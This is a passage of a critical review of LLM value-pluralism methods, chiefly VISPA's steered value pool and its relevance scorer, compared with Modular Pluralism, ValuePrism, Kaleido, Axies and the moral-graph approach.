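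This method needs few resources, but several steps can fail. If the daughter in the second text always stays away for the sake of her career, the classifier may learn to detect indifference to careers, so the alternatives have to vary. A hundred pairs may also be too few. When Jin and colleagues used only 80 per cent of the pairs on one mid-sized model, the success rates for hedonism and stimulation held steady, but those for achievement and power fell by about 13 to 40 per cent.

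Some steering directions also damage the text more than others. VISPA's comments had a gibberish rate of 11.8 per cent for truthfulness and zero for spirituality, averaged over its three steering methods. Each value added to the pool therefore needs its own fluency test.

A direction works only in the model it was trained on, because activations have different meanings in different models. Zheng and colleagues steer two small open models, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, and the developer would have to repeat the training for each. She also needs access to the activations, which companies don't give for their closed models. VISPA partly avoids this limit because the model that writes the final answer receives only the finished comments, so it can be a closed model such as ChatGPT.

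The procedure does not check whether the pool already contains a new value. For example, tradition and benevolence cover parts of filial piety, which is central to Confucianism. A developer who added filial piety would get a working direction whether or not the pool already contained it.

### Countries, theories and harms as entries of one kind

Zheng and colleagues use the same procedure for every value so that the directions of values from different sources are comparable. But a model can write pairs about almost any word, and the pairs will follow the word's everyday meaning instead of its meaning in the source.

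This problem is worst for Hofstede's dimensions. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which VISPA cites for them, uses them to score countries, as Hofstede did. It compares survey scores for 20 countries with the answers of ten language models told to play an average person from each. The models gave similar answers for different countries, near the middle of most scales. That is a good reason to want cultural perspectives in a pool, but it doesn't show that six entries named after the dimensions can provide them.

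Hofstede would probably have objected to applying his country-level dimensions to individuals, as a pair of texts does when it describes one person who does or doesn't defer to a boss. In *Hofstede and Migliore*, a published rebuttal and response, he repeats that his dimensions are "meaningless as descriptors of individuals". He also complains that an article comparing cultures treated its 216 respondents as 216 cases when it had only two.

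In two of VISPA's published examples, the comments don't match Hofstede's definitions of the values they were steered toward. For a query about eating a mango with dirty hands, the masculinity comment treats worry about cleanliness as excessive caution and going ahead as a sign of toughness. Hofstede's masculinity is about competition and material success. In the other example, a vet is treating an animal in severe pain from an incurable disease, and the indulgence comment is about relieving the animal's distress. For Hofstede, indulgence means that a society lets people gratify their desires fairly freely. Both comments are perspectives someone might hold, so they may still be useful in an answer, but they don't represent any culture that Hofstede measured.

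Most of the six names also refer to only one end of a scale, so collectivism and restraint have no entries. In principle, a developer could push the model toward the opposite end by subtracting a direction instead of adding it, but the selection step could not choose collectivism or restraint without an entry for it.

Whole ethical theories cause a different problem, because a value like security is a single consideration, whereas a theory is a method for weighing many of them. In Ross's case of the promised meeting and the road accident, a single entry for "deontology" doesn't determine which duty comes first. If his seven duties were separate entries, the pool could represent both sides. In the example of the vet, the comments for deontology, virtue ethics and commonsense morality all recommend discussing humane options with the owner. Their different reasons for that choice are useful,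 but a developer who includes three theories will often get fewer than three positions.

Turning a theory into pairs can also narrow it. Xu and colleagues took their pairs for utilitarianism from an existing dataset that ranks scenarios by how pleasant they are. In one pair, two brothers visit a malt shop. They get free milkshakes in one scenario, and one of them buys a giant cream cheese shake in the other. A direction learned from such pairs would track pleasantness for the people in the story, which is closer to hedonism than to the greatest well-being for everyone. VISPA's pairs are newly written, so they may not have this flaw, but they still have to express an entire theory in the same short form.

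The two harms, toxicity and harmfulness, are the oddest entries, because hardly anyone holds them as values. It is also unclear from their names which way the model is being steered. VISPA's template asks for one text that strongly expresses the entry and one that avoids or opposes it, which, taken literally, would push the model toward harm. In the mango example, the harmfulness comment instead advises washing one's hands. Xu and colleagues had likewise used harmless requests as the positive examples for harmfulness. The toxicity comment on the mango praises the act extravagantly and ignores the hygiene question, but contains neither an insult nor a warning against insults. Zheng and colleagues describe it as "value drift". Anyone who reuses the pool would do better to rename harmfulness "avoiding harm" and either redefine toxicity or drop it.

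Xu and colleagues were more careful about the differences between their seven items, which they called "value concepts" to acknowledge their diversity. They sorted the concepts by branch of ethics. Commonsense morality, deontology and utilitarianism went under normative ethics, the study of what is right. Fairness went under descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe, because their data on it concerned social stereotypes. Truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness went under applied ethics. They also warned that harmfulness is broad enough to overlap with the others.

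### Overlap and gaps

Nobody merged the overlapping entries from the five sources, so the pool contains values that mean nearly the same thing. A fair test of whether two such values differ is whether they would lead to different answers to any question.

| Neighbouring entries | A question that could divide them |
|---|---|
| Justice, fairness | Should a court punish a thief whose victim has forgiven him? Justice may require it, while fairness has little to add |
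| Tradition, conformity, Confucianism | Should staff obey a new boss who abolishes an old custom? Conformity favours obeying, tradition favours the custom, and Confucianism could support either |
| Security, uncertainty avoidance | Should someone take a permanent job with vague duties? Security favours it, uncertainty avoidance doesn't |
| Self-direction, individualism | Has a man chosen well if he freely decides to live for his family? Self-direction has no objection, individualism might |
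| Hedonism, indulgence | None that is obvious |

Zheng and colleagues respond to the charge of redundancy by saying that some redundancy widens coverage. This is reasonable for most rows of the table, since a developer who deleted fairness or uncertainty avoidance would lose an argument that somebody might make. It fails for hedonism and indulgence. VISPA normally uses six values per query, and the six for the mango query included both. Their comments both recommend enjoying the fruit now, so one consideration takes up two of the six places.

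The pool fills several gaps in Schwartz's ten values. It has separate entries for honour and spirituality, Confucianism covers filial piety, and deontology allows for arguments based on a promise. But the moral foundations and human rights are missing as groups. The pool includes fairness, and benevolence covers much of care, but loyalty, authority and sanctity have no entries. Someone who finds selling a kidney degrading would have to appeal to spirituality or tradition, even if they are neither religious nor traditional.

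Rights are even harder to reconstruct from the values in the pool. If a hospital turns away a man who can't pay, treating him would be benevolent and refusing him may be unjust, but no value in the pool is specifically about what he can claim from the state. One of VISPA's test scenarios is about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer. Its reference values are protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law. Universalism includes concern for nature, but the pool has no value devoted to property rights.

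The pool also has no entries for health, privacy, knowledge or meaning in life. The omission of health is surprising because VISPA's main benchmark is about healthcare. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the 31 values limit what their system can express, and that working only in English limits its cultural reach.

### What the similarity of descriptions can show

As evidence of the pool's breadth, Zheng and colleagues wrote a short description of each value and computed the description's embedding. They present the results as a map, where descriptions with similar embeddings lie close together, and a table of the cosine similarity between each pair of descriptions. They conclude that the values are semantically diverse because the descriptions spread over several regions of the map and the similarities vary.

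The similarity table helps identify possible duplicates. If two descriptions have a very high similarity, someone should compare the entries and perhaps remove one. Low similarities throughout the table would also rule out the simplest kind of duplication, where one entry paraphrases another.

It can't establish much more than that, because the result depends on the wording of the descriptions. If the description of "justice" mentions courts and that of "fairness" mentions equal shares, the two values look further apart than if both descriptions mention giving people their due. The map is weaker evidence than the table, because its scale is arbitrary and even 31 words for kindness would spread out across it. Neither can show which values are missing from the pool, such as health and privacy. Opposed values can also have similar descriptions, and in training experiments the similarity of descriptions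 predicted almost nothing about how values interact.

The table's caption uses the term "value concept vectors", which a reader could mistake for the directions that VISPA steers with. Comparing those directions would be more relevant, and Jin and colleagues did so for Schwartz's ten values in a middle layer of Llama-2-7b-chat. Values from the same higher-order group tended to have similar directions, as Schwartz's theory would suggest, but so did security and self-direction, which he places on opposing sides. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands values differently from people. The similarity may also come from how they produced their pairs of positive and negative texts. In their prompts, they suggested ending every positive text with a satisfying demonstration of its value and asked for every negative text to express resistance, so all ten directions may share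 a component related to affirming and resisting in general.

A developer needs to know whether two entries lead to different comments on the same question, and even the directions are only a step toward finding that out. When Zheng and colleagues replaced all their directions with random ones, VISPA's coverage scores dropped sharply, so the learned directions do carry information about values. But a test of the whole pool at once can't detect two entries that produce the same advice.

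## How values are chosen for a query

If VISPA steered a model toward all 31 values for every query, someone who asked about wearing a mask on a train would get comments about masculinity, karma and long-term orientation as well as safety and freedom. Irrelevant values would also distort the distributional mode, which averages the answers that each value supports. Suppose six relevant values each give option A 80 per cent, and the other 25, which have no bearing on the question, each give it 50 per cent. The average for option A is 80 per cent over the six relevant values, but about 56 per cent over all 31.

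Writing comments is also slow. Six comments took 37 seconds with LLaMA2-7B on Zheng and colleagues' hardware, and at that rate 31 would take over three minutes. Scoring every value for relevance took only 6.6 seconds.

### Scoring the values and keeping six

VISPA scores relevance with a natural language inference model. Given a premise and a hypothesis, such a model estimates whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Hugging Face's *Model Card for DeBERTa-v3-base-tasksource-nli*, which describes the model VISPA uses, pairs the premise "there is a cat" with the hypothesis "there is a black cat". The model labels this pair neutral with 99.5 per cent confidence, since the cat could be any colour.

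A developer can use the same model to sort texts into categories it was not trained on, by turning each category into a hypothesis. If the premise is "one day I will see the world", the hypothesis "this text is about travel" should get a higher entailment score than "this text is about cooking". VISPA uses the query as the premise and turns each value into a hypothesis like "this situation involves benevolence".

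The scorer has 184 million parameters, while the models VISPA steers have seven or eight billion. Hugging Face lists the scorer's accuracy as 89 per cent on one standard inference test. It lists 52 per cent on the hardest round of another test, whose examples people wrote to make such models fail. Random guessing there would give about 33 per cent.

VISPA keeps the six highest-scoring values, and a small steered model writes one comment for each. A second model then uses the comments differently in each mode. In Overton mode, it merges all six into one answer. In steerable mode, it answers from the single comment that best fits the requested perspective. In distributional mode, it estimates from each comment how likely each answer option is, then averages the six estimates with equal weight.

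VISPA always keeps six values, whatever their scores. In a test question about whether a coach should support or dismiss an athlete with mental health concerns, the sixth value scored 0.87. In another, about affordable health care for future generations, the sixth value scored 0.79. A value scoring 0.80 would therefore get a comment on the second question but not on the first. A developer could instead keep every value above a threshold, but the number of comments, and the computation needed to generate them, would then vary from query to query.

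### Six values for an oil rig

This selection can miss relevant values, as in the scenario about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies. A language model wrote four reference values for the scenario: protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law. VISPA chose the following six values.

| Value chosen | Score | Closest reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.94 | Protection of life |
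| Justice | 0.91 | Rule of law, in part |
| Virtue ethics | 0.89 | None |
| Harmfulness | 0.86 | Protection of life |
| Utilitarianism | 0.85 | Protection of life |
| Achievement | 0.85 | None |

Zheng and colleagues present this as an example of effective selection, but it omits property rights and environmental protection. The pool has no entry for property rights, so no selection rule could have chosen them. Universalism, which includes protecting nature, was in the pool but did not reach the top six. A better scorer or a larger number of selected values would fix this selection failure. The comment on harmfulness might still mention an oil spill by chance.

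For another scenario, "Redirecting a trolley to kill several people instead of one", benevolence scored 0.97, although the act is not benevolent. The scorer therefore seems to measure whether a value is relevant to a situation, not whether the situation supports it. Relevance is the right thing to measure, because a value may matter most when an act violates it. But achievement also made the top six, with 0.89, and harmfulness did not, which is hard to defend in a scenario about killing people.

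### Whether selection improves the answers

Zheng and colleagues tested the selection step by replacing it with a fixed set, Schwartz's ten values, and running both setups with six combining models. In Overton mode, they measured the value coverage score, which is the share of reference values that the final answer reflects. In steerable mode they measured accuracy, and in distributional mode they measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the system's spread of answers and the target spread, which is 0 when the two are identical. The counts changed when they revised the paper.

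| Mode | Selection better, earlier version | Selection better, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 of 6 models | 4 of 6 models |
| Steerable | 5 of 6 models | 3 of 6 models |
| Distributional | 6 of 6 models | 5 of 6 models, with one tie |

The differences in Overton mode are small. In the earlier version, selection changed the score by −1.4 to +2.4 percentage points, with an average gain of 0.3. The scores have a margin of error of about one point, and only two of the six differences exceed it, one in each direction. Distributional mode has the most convincing gains. With LLaMA2-7B as the combining model, for example, the distance fell from 0.257 to 0.183. This makes sense because irrelevant values do the most damage when the system averages them.

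However, this comparison changes the pool, the selection and the number of comments at once. The fixed set contains only Schwartz's values, while the selected six can be any of the 31 in the pool. In distributional mode, about four fifths of the selected values come from outside Schwartz's ten, most often truthfulness, commonsense morality and fairness. The gain could mean that those three suit the test questions, and a developer who applied them to every query might do just as well. Six values drawn at random from the same 31 make a fairer comparison, because only the choice of values differs.

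An appendix on prompt wording (E.8) also uses Schwartz's ten values, but it doesn't separate the effect of the pool from that of selection, because the scorer never chooses six of those ten. Replacing a multiple-choice prompt with an open question raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 42.3 to 54.9 per cent with the same ten values and the same steered model, whereas the largest gain from selection in steerable mode was 5.7 points. Zheng and colleagues conclude that steerable results depend mainly on how faithfully each comment expresses its value.

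### Results of the whole system

VISPA as a whole did well in Overton mode on the main benchmark, a set of health questions called VITAL. With the steering method from the selection test and LLaMA3-8B writing the comments, its final answers reflected 31 to 44 per cent of the reference values, depending on the combining model. *Modular Pluralism* (2024), an earlier system that combines comments from several small models, reached 15 to 25 per cent. Ethos, which writes answers from several personas, reached 21 to 44 per cent. VISPA beat *Modular Pluralism* with all seven combining models tested and Ethos with five of them.

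In steerable mode, models often did better with no method. When asked whether a named value supports a situation, Qwen2.5-14B was right 72.1 per cent of the time by itself and 63.9 per cent with VISPA. The more recent Gemma-3-12B fell from 72.5 to 63.1 per cent. A comment from a weaker model may distract a model that already follows instructions well.

Two people who co-wrote the VISPA paper compared anonymised pairs of answers to 100 VITAL scenarios. They preferred VISPA more often than the alternatives, as did GPT-4o, but they recorded more ties than GPT-4o, especially against Ethos. Removing the system's name may not have hidden from them which answers were VISPA's, because its published answers have a recognisable style. Two of those answers, for example, open by announcing a structured analysis and continue under bold ethical headings.

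Those headings also make it hard to credit the selection step for the good results. The published answer about removing a tumour discusses beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice, the four standard principles of medical ethics. Only justice is in the pool under that name, and the combining model may have supplied the rest from its own training. *Modular Pluralism* reports that, on average, the final answers in its own system reflected only 51 per cent of the comments, and 34 per cent of their sentences contained material found in none of the comments. A final answer can therefore cover a reference value that the selection step missed, or omit one that it found.

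### Which values reach the top six

VISPA selects six of its 31 values for each query, and it selects some far more often than others. If it used them all equally, each would be selected for 19.4 per cent of queries (6/31).

| Value | In the top six, Overton | In the top six, distributional |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 66.4% | 49.4% |
| Commonsense morality | 53.1% | 76.3% |
| Justice | 46.0% | 18.4% |
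| Fairness | 32.1% | 74.4% |
| Toxicity | 24.8% | 6.1% |
| Confucianism | 21.9% | 2.2% |
| Truthfulness | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Security | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| Deontology | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| Face | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| Ubuntu | 0.7% | 0.0% |

In Overton mode, harmfulness, commonsense morality, justice, benevolence and achievement take 41 per cent of the places. The four non-WEIRD constructs (face, karma, honour and spirituality) take 4.5 per cent, but would take 12.9 per cent if all values were used equally. In distributional mode, truthfulness, commonsense morality and fairness alone take 40 per cent of the places. This suggests that selection is more concentrated than in Overton mode, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as broader and more even.

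Unequal use may be reasonable, since avoiding harm matters to more questions than power distance does. The health scenarios in the main benchmark are in English, and harm is an obvious concern in medicine. Safety and a doctor's duties are obvious concerns too, yet security appears in only 9 per cent of the Overton selections and deontology in 1.9 per cent. The statistics also seem to include more than the health scenarios, because deontology came first for 0.04 per cent of the Overton queries, and just one of VITAL's 1,649 Overton scenarios would be 0.06 per cent.

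The scorer could also favour some values because of its training. Hugging Face lists HatemojiBuild, a collection of hateful and harmless messages containing emoji, among the scorer's training data, so its training included recognising harmful text. This is weak evidence, because the dataset is one of hundreds. The scorer may also respond to the form of a query. Truthfulness is rarely the main issue in a survey question about government priorities, but it reached the top six for the one about health care for future generations. The distributional tests consist of survey questions and two-option dilemmas, so a response to their form could explain why truthfulness appears 89 per cent of the time.

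The names of the values probably affect their shares most. "Commonsense morality" consists of everyday words, whereas "deontology" is a technical term that people rarely use when they describe a duty. "Ubuntu" is also the name of a computer operating system, and "face" also means a part of the body. Confucianism gets more than its equal share in Overton mode, which would be strange if the scorer were simply bad at non-Western ideas. A developer could easily test the effect of names by renaming deontology "doing one's duty" and Ubuntu "being human through others", then scoring the same queries again. If their shares rose, the old names were part of the problem; otherwise, the developer could try another scorer.

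Whatever the cause, a value that almost never reaches the top six adds almost nothing to the answers. The selection step therefore brings back much of the imbalance that the non-WEIRD constructs were meant to correct.

### One consideration in two places

VISPA scores each value separately, regardless of which others it has already chosen. Two values with nearly the same meaning tend to get similar scores, so they often enter the top six together. For the question about the coach, fairness scored 0.95 and justice 0.91. Hedonism and indulgence both entered the top six for the mango query.

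In distributional mode, such a pair pulls the average toward the answer they share. Suppose hedonism and indulgence each put 90 per cent on eating the mango now, and the other four values each put 50 per cent on it. The average is (2 × 90 + 4 × 50) / 6, or about 63 per cent. If another value at 50 per cent replaced indulgence, the average would be about 57 per cent.

Search engines also have to deal with near-identical results, and a common method is to choose results one at a time, subtracting a penalty for similarity to those already chosen. Suppose we choose values the same way and hedonism is already on the list. Indulgence scores 0.88 and tradition 0.80. The penalty is 0.3 times a value's similarity to hedonism, which is 0.8 for indulgence and 0.2 for tradition. Indulgence drops to 0.88 − 0.24 = 0.64 and tradition to 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74, so tradition is added next. The answer might then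 mention how the person's family eats mangoes.

The penalty needs a good measure of similarity, and embeddings of short descriptions don't provide one. Comparing the comments would be more accurate but slower, because the system would have to write a few extra comments and discard the repeats.

### Letting every perspective comment

*Modular Pluralism* uses its whole pool for every query instead of choosing values in advance. The pool consists of six small language models, each trained on news or social media from the political left, centre or right to represent a community. Each model generates a comment on the query. In Overton mode, a larger model summarises the six comments. In steerable mode, the larger model selects the comment that best reflects the requested perspective.

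The researchers compared this with routing, in which the system sends each query to the community model that seems to fit best, and only that model comments. The task in the steerable test was to judge whether a given value supports a situation, opposes it or could do either. With ChatGPT as the larger model, the full system was right 73.0 per cent of the time and routing 45.5 per cent. ChatGPT alone was right 60.0 per cent of the time, so a badly chosen comment was worse than none. Choosing from finished comments worked better than choosing a model from the query alone, though it required six comments instead of one.

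Distributional mode weights each community by its share of the population. Suppose three communities make up 30, 30 and 40 per cent of a country, and their comments lead the larger model to give "yes" probabilities of 90, 20 and 50 per cent respectively. The combined probability is 0.3 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.4 × 50, or 53 per cent. VISPA's equal weights are not based on population shares, because a value's relevance to a question does not indicate how many people hold it.

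Because every model in the pool comments, a new perspective also can't go unused the way Ubuntu does in VISPA. When the researchers added a model trained on texts about Asian cultures, the distance from survey answers in Japan and India fell by an average of 5.2 per cent. A model for African cultures reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7 per cent. However, adding models for cultures around the world made the system worse at matching American groups' opinions. Running every model is practical with six but would be much less so with 31, and each new community requires a collection of its texts and some training.

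### Priorities and people's judgements

Once the values are chosen, a system must still decide how much each one should count. Guo, Yao and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models*, object that existing methods often treat values as independent and equally important. Their system, COUPLE, uses a causal model of how values depend on one another, which ones take priority, and how they lead to behaviour. It then reasons about how an answer would have to change to fit a different set of priorities. The same objection applies to VISPA's distributional mode, which gives its top six values equal weight.

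People can also decide which values apply. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a moral graph. Participants say where they think a value applies and which of two values is wiser in a particular context. Each value is a point in the graph, and two values are linked when participants broadly agree that one is wiser than the other. An algorithm such as PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by their links, then determines which values should guide the model in that context. A value ranks highly if people judge it wiser than other highly ranked values.

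This rule probably reflects what people think matters better than an inference model's score does. But it is designed to find the wisest values. A developer who wanted an Overton answer would also have to keep some lower-ranked values, because such an answer should include reasonable views even if most participants would rank them low.

### Finding the values of a context first

Another approach is to decide which values matter for a topic before any query arrives. *What Values should an Agent Align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) defines a context-specific value as one that applies within a context and is defined for that context. For example, privacy applies to sharing information on social media, but physical health probably doesn't. Privacy can mean being left alone or controlling who collects one's data, and only the second definition fits that context well. *Understanding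 the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2026) similarly notes that AI guidelines often state values so vaguely that developers have to interpret them for the problem at hand.

For a decision about green energy, people could choose between security and self-direction, or between energy independence and preserving the landscape. Liscio and colleagues expected the second pair of values to be easier for ordinary people to express and more useful to decision makers.

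The Axies method finds such values in what people write about a topic. One collection has about 60,000 opinions from Dutch citizens on relaxing Covid-19 measures. That is too many for each annotator to read, so the software chooses what each one reads next. It converts every opinion, and every value the annotator has written down, into an embedding. It then measures how far each unread opinion is from the nearest opinion already shown to the group or value already noted by that annotator, and picks the opinion with the greatest distance, which is the least like anything covered so far. Annotators first list values separately, then merge their lists in discussion.

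One opinion in the collection is that loneliness and isolation kill more people than the virus. The resulting values include economic prosperity and mental health, which has loneliness, stress and quality of life as keywords. VISPA has no entry for health, so the closest values it could choose for the same opinion are harmfulness, security or benevolence.

Six annotators in two groups of three produced lists of values for Covid-19 measures and for sustainable energy. Two policy experts and 72 crowdworkers then compared these lists with Schwartz's. Liscio and colleagues found that the new values were more specific to their context and more suitable for labelling opinions than Schwartz's, and that the two groups produced consistent lists. This consistency is encouraging, but there were only two groups, and both worked on topics the Dutch public had already written a great deal about.

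Axies needs a collection of opinions and several people's time for every topic. This is reasonable for a government consulting citizens on energy policy, but a general chatbot gets questions on topics nobody has prepared a list of values for. A developer could prepare lists for a few common topics, such as health care and family disputes, and use a general pool for the rest.

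## Writing the values for each situation instead of keeping a list

Liscio and colleagues needed several annotators to write a list of values for each new topic. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) instead had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, write the values for each situation.

The situations came from users of the public demo of Delphi, an earlier AI system that judged whether actions were morally acceptable. Users had typed in 1.3 million queries, and Sorensen and colleagues kept about 31,000, mostly by removing those that did not describe an action or had nothing to do with morality. For each situation, GPT-4 listed the relevant values, rights and duties, gave a short reason for each, and marked whether each one supported the action, opposed it or could do either. In one situation, a man drives 50 miles an hour over the speed limit to get his wife to a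 hospital. Her well-being, her right to healthcare and his duty to protect his family support the speeding, while safety and the duty to obey the law oppose it.

The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 entries, about seven per situation, and cost $1,043.80 to generate. It can express rights and duties, which Schwartz's ten values can't. Its entries overlap a great deal because nobody merged the different wordings, of which there are about 4,200 for values, 4,600 for rights and 12,800 for duties. "Duty of honesty", "duty to be honest", "duty to be truthful" and "duty to tell the truth" all appear separately. This does little harm if only one of them comes up in a given situation, but it means nobody knows how many distinct considerations the dataset contains.

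### What people found missing

Three crowdworkers reviewed each entry for a tenth of the situations. All three rated 91 per cent of the entries as good and accepted 87 per cent of the labels for support or opposition. When asked to add anything missing, they made a suggestion 0.35 per cent of the time. This low rate is weak evidence of good coverage, because thinking of a missing value is much harder than approving one. Sorensen and colleagues used GPT-4 partly because they found it difficult to write comprehensive lists.

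In another study, about 600 Americans from varied backgrounds said whether they personally agreed with the entries for 100 situations, and whether a perspective of theirs was missing. They agreed 81 per cent of the time and reported a missing perspective 30 per cent of the time. The 30 per cent is probably too high, because many of these replies were just "yes" or something like "do what is correct". But the true rate of gaps could still be well above the earlier figure of 0.35 per cent.

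Sorensen and colleagues found no significant differences between demographic groups after correcting for the number of tests, but individual entries could still divide people. One entry gave the duty to protect life as a reason to shelter a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851, and 16 of 17 liberals agreed with it, but only 7 of 17 conservatives did. Everyone in the study lived in the United States, so it can't show what people elsewhere would have found missing.

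The researchers also looked for 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found matches for 40. The exception was protection from arbitrary interference with one's privacy, family or home, although "right to privacy" appears in the dataset. Some of the matches are generous, such as matching the right to a social and international order in which everyone's rights can be realised with "the right to freedom". Even so, ValuePrism covers rights far better than VISPA's pool, which has no entries for them.

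### Kaleido and its duplicates

Sorensen and colleagues used ValuePrism to train Kaleido, a smaller model that writes values, rights and duties for a new situation, scores their relevance, and predicts whether each supports or opposes the action. It responds to details that a fixed list may not cover. When Leticia kisses Marco, affection and consent are relevant. If Marco is sick, health also becomes relevant and counts against the kiss, but VISPA's pool doesn't include health.

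Kaleido learned to score relevance from examples in which the entries GPT-4 had written for a situation counted as relevant and entries from other situations counted as irrelevant. The score therefore estimates whether GPT-4 would have listed a value, which may differ from whether people find it relevant. To check, the researchers had 18 people judge each of about 700 entries. The share who called an entry relevant correlated with Kaleido's score at only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on the size of the model. The correlation may be low partly because people called most entries relevant, which left little variation to predict.

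To produce a list, the system generates 100 candidates and sorts them by relevance. It then goes through them in order, keeping a candidate only if it is relevant enough and not too similar, in wording or embedding, to one already kept. About eight remain. When crowdworkers compared these lists with GPT-4's, they preferred the system's lists 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 50 per cent when the system skipped the similarity check. The lists were equally long with and without the check, so removing duplicates seems to help.

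The system compares values only with values, rights with rights, and duties with duties. For "Stealing candy from a baby", it lists the same consideration three times, as the value of respect for others' property, the baby's right to have their property respected, and the duty to respect others' property. To judge an action, the system multiplies each entry's relevance by its support or opposition and adds up the results. If all three entries have a relevance of 0.9 and fully oppose the theft, property contributes −2.7 to the total instead of −0.9.

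A model that writes values freely can also invent a reason for anything. Sorensen and colleagues tested this with ten plainly good actions and ten plainly bad ones, such as genocide, and the system produced no reasons against the good ones or for the bad ones. But in a milder case, from a set of ten randomly chosen outputs, it listed compassion and gratitude as values that support high-fiving someone because their dog has died.

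### A model's list as the answer key

ValuePrism later became a benchmark. *Modular Pluralism* used its entries as reference values, and Zheng and colleagues tested VISPA on the same benchmark in 2026. With LLaMA2-13B as the combining model, VISPA's answers reflected 30.3 per cent of the reference values, compared with 30.0 per cent for Ethos and 22.2 per cent for *Modular Pluralism*.

These scores measure how closely an answer agrees with what GPT-4 listed in 2023. An answer gets no credit for raising a consideration that GPT-4 left out, however much it matters to the person asking. Adding karma or face to a pool of values improves a developer's score only where GPT-4 mentioned something similar. The crowdworkers' approval suggests that most of the reference values are reasonable, so a low score probably reveals omissions, but a high score is only weak evidence that an answer covers the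 values GPT-4 tends to overlook.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that most never define values and use preferences instead. They also warn that when models write the training data and judge the results, people may lose ways to contest the values. ValuePrism defines its terms, and people checked a sample of it, but someone who thinks a reference value is wrong can't change how a benchmark scores the answers.

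### Values as what people pay attention to

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman wanted people to supply the values. In *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, they object that abstract words like "justice" or "family" have too little substance to guide a model. In one of their examples, a parent is overwhelmed because their son won't take his prescribed Ritalin. The researchers prompted Claude 2.1 to pick the most relevant principle from its constitution, a list of principles for its behaviour. It picked one about supporting life, liberty and personal security, which gives a model little guidance on what to say to the parent.

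Values cards define a value by what someone pays attention to when making a choice. Someone who picks a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second check is part of a value, because it reflects something the person cherishes, while the first is just a practical requirement. Each card has a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of things to pay attention to.

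At least three different cards cover "honesty". "Epistemic Humility" involves paying attention to doubts about one's claims and the limits of one's methods. "Honest Exchange" involves paying attention to precise phrasing and to openings for the other person to share what they know. "Embodied Authenticity" involves paying attention to bodily sensations that show whether one means what one is saying. A model told only to be honest could follow any of these. The cards are more specific than Schwartz's values, but they also depart from his definition, in which a value holds across situations.

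### Building the moral graph

The Meaning Alignment Institute, where Klingefjord and Edelman work, tried the method on 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. A Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and a third person asks which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider, asked for personal stories, and turned the replies into a card the participant could edit. Ninety-seven per cent of participants finished with a card.

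The system then looked for duplicates by using embeddings to find similar cards and having a language model decide whether they expressed the same value. Two cards counted as the same only if people following them would pay attention to exactly the same things. This test compares how the values guide a choice rather than how they are worded. When asked afterwards, 95 per cent of participants felt the merged card represented them well.

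To link the cards, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and each participant read three of them and said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call a value wiser in a context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one. The new value might clarify what the old one was about, or balance it with other concerns. If most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the graph got an arrow from the old value to the new one. In the case of a child who lacks motivation, participants thought it was wiser to ignite curiosity than to instill discipline. They didn't think moving between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment made someone wiser, so neither ranks above the other in the graph.

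The finished moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, which also counts indirect judgements. "Informed Autonomy", the value that women who had considered an abortion expressed most often, rose under PageRank as more judgements came in, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes alone. The researchers take this as a sign that the method brings out relevant experience without anyone naming experts in advance, though it is only one example.

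### How much the agreement shows

About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and the same share thought their value had ended up in a fair position, even if others had judged another value wiser. The process also scored higher on such questions than two online consultations in which people voted on one another's statements.

The stories may have produced some of this agreement. Klingefjord and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. In the story about discipline, the narrator is exhausted and uninspired until a conversation about astronomy awakens her curiosity. A story about a curious person who never finished anything might have led participants to vote the other way. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A simple test would be to show half the participants the reverse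 story.

Participants also saw cards from their own question mixed with cards from the other two, and selected the ones they thought were wise to apply. They chose 38.2 per cent of the cards from their own question and 38.3 per cent of the others. The researchers conclude that the values carry over to new situations. The result could also mean that many cards are agreeable enough to suit almost any question, which would weaken the claim that the cards give specific guidance.

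The one interview published in full suggests that some disagreements disappeared when the chatbot wrote the cards. The participant began by saying that abortion was murder and that the baby had a soul. Her card, "Religious Adherence", asks ChatGPT to help users follow their own religious beliefs, and doesn't mention the sanctity of life. She accepted it only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate hers. The chatbot replied that the card would guide ChatGPT's interactions with her specifically, although the researchers were building a graph for a shared model. They count the interview as a success because it moved her from a slogan to a personal value, but it also removed her original claim.

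### The case for keeping a list

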